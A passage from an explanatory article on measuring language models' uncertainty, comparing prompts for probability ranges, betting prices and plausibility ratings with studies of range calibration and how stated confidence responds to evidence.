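The lower probability of a combination of answers is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers in it, so the gap can never exceed 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of all the answers. Calculating the exact gap takes too long for long lists, because each extra answer doubles the number of combinations.

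The shortcut ignores the upper probabilities, so its score can be too high. If the upper probabilities in the first case are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30, the largest gap is 0.20, but the shortcut gives 0.30. A single answer needs no shortcut, because its score is the upper probability minus the lower one.

A third prompt is used when the list of answers may be incomplete. The model rates how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is correct. These ratings do not have to add up to 1. The second-order score is the second-highest rating divided by the highest, so if the top two ratings are 0.9 and 0.45, the score is 0.5.

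The checking program can make the prices in one reply add up to $1, but it cannot make them agree with the model's answers in another conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) measured how often models' stated probabilities would guarantee a bettor a profit. That rate depended strongly on whether the researchers asked for the probabilities in one dialogue or in separate conversations.

### What "first-order" means here

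Yang and colleagues use "first-order uncertainty" mainly to mean that a question has several correct answers. In one of their examples, the question is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, and the options include both England and Wales, which hosted it together. Knowing more about cricket would not help a model choose between them.

The betting prompt works less well when more than one answer is correct. If England and Wales both count as correct, both bets pay, and a well-informed bettor would pay up to $1 for each. The prompt requires the prices to add up to $1, so the model must cut each to about $0.50. De Finetti's rule requires that total only when the answers exclude one another. The prices are therefore no longer fair, though the resulting score can still detect ambiguity.

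The definition is also hard to apply to forecasts. The question of how coin A will land next has exactly one correct answer, yet nearly all the uncertainty about it comes from the randomness of the toss. Yang and colleagues tested their method on puzzles and factual questions, but not on forecasts.

### An experiment with scrambled letters

Their most informative experiment uses a puzzle in which the researchers control both kinds of uncertainty. A hidden rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. The researchers also changed each letter of the result to lower case with a fixed probability, which they call ambiguity noise. They gave GPT-5-mini some worked examples and asked it to transform a new string.

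The researchers ignored capitalization when marking answers, so RNCCY and RnCCy both counted as correct. More noise therefore increases the variety of correct answers without changing the rule. More examples make the rule easier to work out but don't change the noise.

In the first test, the model always received 80 examples, while the noise rose from 0 to 50%. The entropy of the betting prices rose roughly in line with the noise. So did the uncertainty from an ordinary prompt, calculated as 1 minus the model's stated probability that the answer is correct. The ranges between the lower and upper probabilities hardly changed, which is correct because the model had learned the rule equally well throughout. The plausibility ratings were somewhat more sensitive to the noise.

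In the second test, the noise stayed at 25% while the number of examples rose to 80. The model made fewer errors as it saw more examples, and its ranges narrowed at a similar rate. The uncertainty implied by its single stated confidence stayed high instead of falling with the errors.

This is good evidence that a prompt can draw out something that behaves like second-order uncertainty. The researchers ran each setting 25 times, with five sets of examples and five repeats of each. But they used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so the result may not extend to subjects where evidence can't be counted as easily as worked examples can.

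The single stated confidence may also have been more accurate than it seems, if the model took "correct" to mean an exact match, including capitals. With 25% noise, the most probable version of a four-letter result is all capitals, and its probability is only 0.75⁴, or 32%. A model that knew the rule perfectly should then report an uncertainty of 0.68, however many more examples it saw. In that case, the model's response to the ordinary prompt would have been an accurate answer to a first-order question.

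### Results on real questions

Yang and colleagues next tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions, using 200 questions from each set and repeating every test five times. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test in many subjects. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions, some with several correct answers.

The table covers questions with only one correct answer. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The range score here is the width of the range for the answer the model chose.

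| | GPT-5, single confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the range and the single confidence performed almost equally well. The difference on MMLU-Pro was 0.003, while the standard deviation across the repeats was 0.008 for the range and 0.019 for the single confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range did better on all three sets, by 0.041 to 0.053, which is about twice the typical standard deviation.

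Some of Gemini's improvement may come from considering alternative answers. Another method asks for the four most likely answers with a probability for each, then uses only the first probability. On MMLU-Pro, this raised Gemini's score from 0.733 to 0.765, more than half the improvement from using the range. It made almost no difference on AmbigQA, so listing alternatives cannot explain the whole effect. GPT-5 scored 0.873 on MMLU-Pro with this method, slightly higher than with the range.

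For both models, betting prices identified questions with several correct answers better than the other tested methods. Asking directly for the probability that a question was ambiguous did worse, especially on MAQA. When questions could be ambiguous and the model could also lack knowledge, Yang and colleagues multiplied the two scores. The product separated right from wrong answers better than the single scores they compared it with.

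Another test compared the ranges with the models' choices. On AmbigQA, GPT-5 and Gemini most often picked the answer with the highest lower probability, as the worst-case rule recommends. Their choices matched the answer with the highest upper probability less often. The ranges are therefore somewhat related to how the models choose, although an answer with a high lower probability will often have the highest ordinary probability too.

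### No true value to check against

All the figures in the table measure how well a score predicts wrong answers, which is what answer confidence is meant to do. The width of a probability range can predict wrong answers even if it doesn't measure second-order uncertainty. If the lower probability of an answer is 0.95, its range can't be wider than 0.05. Narrow ranges will therefore tend to go with answers to which the model assigns a probability near 1, and wide ranges with answers to which it assigns lower probabilities. A better test would compare answers whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths.

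A direct test would need the correct width for each question, which is not known for real questions. Yang and colleagues use a substitute from Tomov and colleagues (2025), who count how often each possible answer appears with the question's subject in a large collection of text and treat the resulting shares as the true distribution of answers. The distance between this distribution and the model's own stands in for second-order uncertainty.

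Suppose two answers appear equally often in the text, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The distance between these two distributions, by the usual measure, is 0.74 bits. Across both models and both sets of questions, the scores from Yang and colleagues' second-order prompts tracked this measure more closely than scores from the other methods did.

The distance measures how wrong the model's probabilities are by the standard of the text, not how well the evidence supports them. A forecaster who gives coin B a probability of 0.5 has an error of zero if the coin happens to be fair, even though nobody has tossed it. The text may also repeat a popular mistake. A score that follows this distance is useful for finding unreliable answers, but it could still be a poor measure of how much evidence supports a probability.

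### Disagreement, clarification and probes

Other methods avoid asking the model to judge its own uncertainty. One is to ask several models for a probability and use the lowest and highest as a range. If three models assign an answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, the range is 0.10 to 0.35. Yang and colleagues tried this on the letter puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The width of the range predicted which candidate answers were correct much better than the average of the three probabilities did.

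On the real questions, they compared five runs of a single model instead. This method was the best for GPT-5 on all three sets, with scores from 0.775 to 0.880, but it was much less reliable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring only 0.598 on AmbigQA.

Models may agree closely only because they learned from similar text and share the same mistake, or because they are equally ignorant, as they would be about coin B.

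In a method from Hou and colleagues (2024), a model writes several clarifications of a question. The method then samples answers to each and measures how much of the spread in answers disappears. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the model's answers split evenly between two dates, a spread of 1 bit. If the model always gives one date when the question names Britain and the other when it names France, the clarification removes the whole bit, which the method counts as ambiguity. If the answers still split evenly after the question names Britain, the method counts the remaining bit as a lack of knowledge.

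In the tests by Yang and colleagues, this method was worse than the ranges at finding wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro it scored 0.779 for GPT-5 and 0.635 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also cost more than twice as much, because it requires many more answers. Forecasts pose a further problem. No clarification of "Will the next toss land heads?" makes the toss more predictable, so the method would count all the uncertainty about coin A as a lack of knowledge, although almost none of it is.

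Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe is a simple formula trained on labelled examples to estimate some property from these numbers. Ahdritz and colleagues used linear probes in another 2024 paper, *Distinguishing the knowable from the unknowable with language models*. A probe does not depend on the model's ability to describe itself, so it could detect uncertainty that the model does not report.

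Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. They also need training examples labelled with how settled each probability should be. Researchers can calculate those labels for simulated coins but not for elections.

### Describing a spread of answers

A model that cannot describe how its answers vary would probably also struggle to describe how settled its probabilities are. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe how their answers vary in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, using a measure called SelfReflect. If a model names Paris as the main city of France in 75% of its answers, and Toulouse or Marseille in the rest, a good description would give all three cities and their approximate shares.

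1. The researchers ask the model the same question 50 times and keep the answers.
2. The model writes a summary of the answers it might give.
3. The researchers take a further answer from the model and hide one of its words.
4. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary.
5. They measure the distance between the two sets of guesses and average it over many words and questions. A perfect summary would lead to the same guesses as the answers themselves, so lower scores are better.

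The measure is sensitive to small faults. In 94% of cases, it rated a good summary above one that left out some possibilities, while a language model acting as a judge did so in only 48%.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions. When a model summarised its possible answers without first seeing a sample of them, the summary was not reliably better than a single answer. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 91 for a single answer and 96 for a summary written after step-by-step reasoning, where lower is better. Its score improved to 84 when it was first given 20 of its own answers to summarise. Four models trained specifically to reason showed the same pattern.

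On 36% of questions, the large Qwen2.5 model's reasoned summary mentioned several possibilities although its actual answers all agreed. The wording of the prompt could explain part of this error, since a request for every possible answer may lead a model to invent alternatives. Single answers had the opposite problem on 46% of questions, where they gave no sign that the model's answers varied.

These results support the idea that models have poor access to their own internal state, at least the open-weight models of 2025 that Kirchhof and colleagues tested. They also suggest a simple remedy, which is to show a model a sample of its answers, since it can then describe them quite well. But a spread of answers is first-order uncertainty, which is the same for both coins.

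The next table compares what the methods would give for the two coins if a model always assigned heads a probability of 0.5, named heads half the time when it had to pick a side, and gave ranges that matched the evidence.

| Method | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of betting prices | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 minus the sum of lower probabilities | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Disagreement about the probability of heads | 0 | 0 |
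| Spread left after clarifying the question | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Summary of the model's answers | half heads, half tails | half heads, half tails |

Only the lower probabilities distinguish the coins, and they do so only because the table assumes that the model can judge its ranges well.

### Ranges for quantities

There is much more evidence about whether models give good ranges for quantities than for probabilities. If a model says that between 40 and 60 millimetres of rain will fall next month, anyone can check at the end of the month whether the rainfall was within that range. A range of 5% to 20% for the chance of a flood next month can't be checked this way, because whether or not the flood happens, the outcome doesn't show that the right probability was within the range.

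A 90% range for a quantity is a first-order report, because it means the value has a 90% probability of falling inside. Both randomness and ignorance can widen the range. For the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, a 90% range would be about 41 to 59 for coin A and 5 to 95 for coin B. For a coin known to be exactly fair, it would be about 42 to 58, so nearly all the width for coin A comes from the randomness of the tosses, while most of the width for coin B comes from ignorance of the coin.

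Population percentages are a useful intermediate case. If 18% of the adults in a country smoke, a randomly chosen adult has an 18% chance of being a smoker. A range for the percentage is therefore also a range for a probability, and a survey can supply the right value.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, many of them percentages, on personality traits, health and jobs. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a 95% range. Only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning.

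Larger models gave ranges that contained the true value more often. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but had no consistent effect on how many contained the true value.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the failure. One example asks for a percentage of Germans and "a 95% confidence interval", which a statistician could take to mean the sampling error of a survey. If 20% of 1,000 respondents gave an answer, that interval would run from about 17.5% to 22.5%, even if the model was only guessing the 20%. A model that interpreted the question this way would give ranges far too narrow to express its own uncertainty.

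Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them. Suppose a model estimates 20%, with a range from 15% to 25%, and the true value is 38%. The error is 18 points and the range is 10 points wide, so the ratio of error to width is 1.8. The researchers calculated this ratio for 30% of the questions and found the value that about 95% of the ratios did not exceed. If that value were 1.8, every new range would extend 1.8 times its original width on each side of the estimate, so 15–25% would become 2–38%.

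After this correction, close to 95% of the new ranges contained the true value for most models and subjects. The method works if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers. It widens every range in a group by the same factor, so it cannot identify an estimate that is less reliable than the model's original range suggests.

### Do the widths follow the errors?

Ranges should be wider where the estimates are worse. Renda, Ross and Andreas examined this in *OpenEstimate* by asking six models for full distributions over 178 statistics drawn from data on health, jobs and company finance. Many of the statistics, such as the average weight of adults with a particular combination of conditions, were too specific to appear in ordinary text. The instructions specified that each distribution should express uncertainty about the population figure, not variation between individuals.

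The models' distributions were too narrow for health and company finance, but too wide for jobs. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives bell-shaped distributions, 80% of the true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the estimates. For company finance, it took three standard deviations to include 80% of the true values, even with the best models. A model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its errors for health statistics, but often a poor one for company finance and jobs. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

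In one of the prompts, Renda and colleagues also asked the model for a sentence on how certain it was and why, which is close to a confidence rating. They scored only the distributions, so their results do not show whether these sentences were any good.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should have a 90% chance of containing a future quantity, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models got 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and they could search a collection of older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the outcome, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%.

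The researchers could grade these ranges with a proper scoring rule, because a range for a quantity is a first-order claim that one outcome can test. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the outcome's distance outside the range. If the outcome is 65, the penalty is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 for a range from 40 to 60, and 40 for a range from 30 to 70. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the rule to logarithms so that questions with answers in the billions would not outweigh questions with single-digit answers.

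Specifying 90% certainty in the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the outcome from 68.2% to 75.3%. More reasoning also usually helped, unlike in the other two studies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose from 65.4% with little reasoning to 72.6% with a lot, although GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with the most reasoning than with a medium amount.

For every model, ranges tended to be wider on questions where the estimate was further from the truth. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that models can partly recognise difficult questions. Some of the pattern may arise because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model gives the same estimate, 100, and the same range, 80–120, for two questions whose true values are 100 and 50. The relative width is 0.4 for the first question and 0.8 for the second, and the relative error rises from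 0 to 1.

The shares from these studies cannot be compared directly because the studies differed in their questions, target levels and access to information. They found that current models' ranges are usually too narrow. This makes it less likely that models would give good ranges for probabilities without correction, but it does not show how bad those ranges would be.

### How stated confidence responds to evidence

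Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether a model's stated confidence changes as it should. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on questions paired with different kinds of passages. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
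| Correct and relevant | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Correct, with added sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| False | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| About a different question | 0.861 | 70% |
| Reaches the right answer by luck or bad reasoning | 0.902 | 88% |

Correct evidence raised the model's confidence and false evidence lowered it. An irrelevant passage, which should have left confidence unchanged, lowered it more than a false passage did. This effect was smaller when the irrelevant passage came from a completely different field. But on school mathematics problems, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its share of correct answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

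The row with contradictory sentences shows why answer confidence cannot replace a separate report of confidence in the probability. GPT-4o was still right 90.5% of the time, so high answer confidence was reasonable. But conflicting evidence is a common reason for analysts to lower a confidence rating, and a single number could not express both the high answer confidence and the conflict.

Both models are old, and newer ones may respond better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested more recent models on tasks where researchers can calculate exactly how much each piece of evidence should change a probability. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did not update accurately, whatever their family or release year. When models reasoned first, their probabilities were closer to the correct ones.

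Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of passages that contained the same correct answer but differed in quality. One passage in each pair cited a more authoritative source, gave more detail, described more recent findings or reported a controlled experiment. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger passages (p = 0.015), but the models sometimes made more mistakes when the passage cited a more authoritative source or gave more detail.

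The models were sensitive to the quality of sources, which is similar to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the reliability of the evidence. But a better source justifies both giving its answer a higher probability and being surer of that probability. The models reported only one number, so we can't tell from the experiment which changed.
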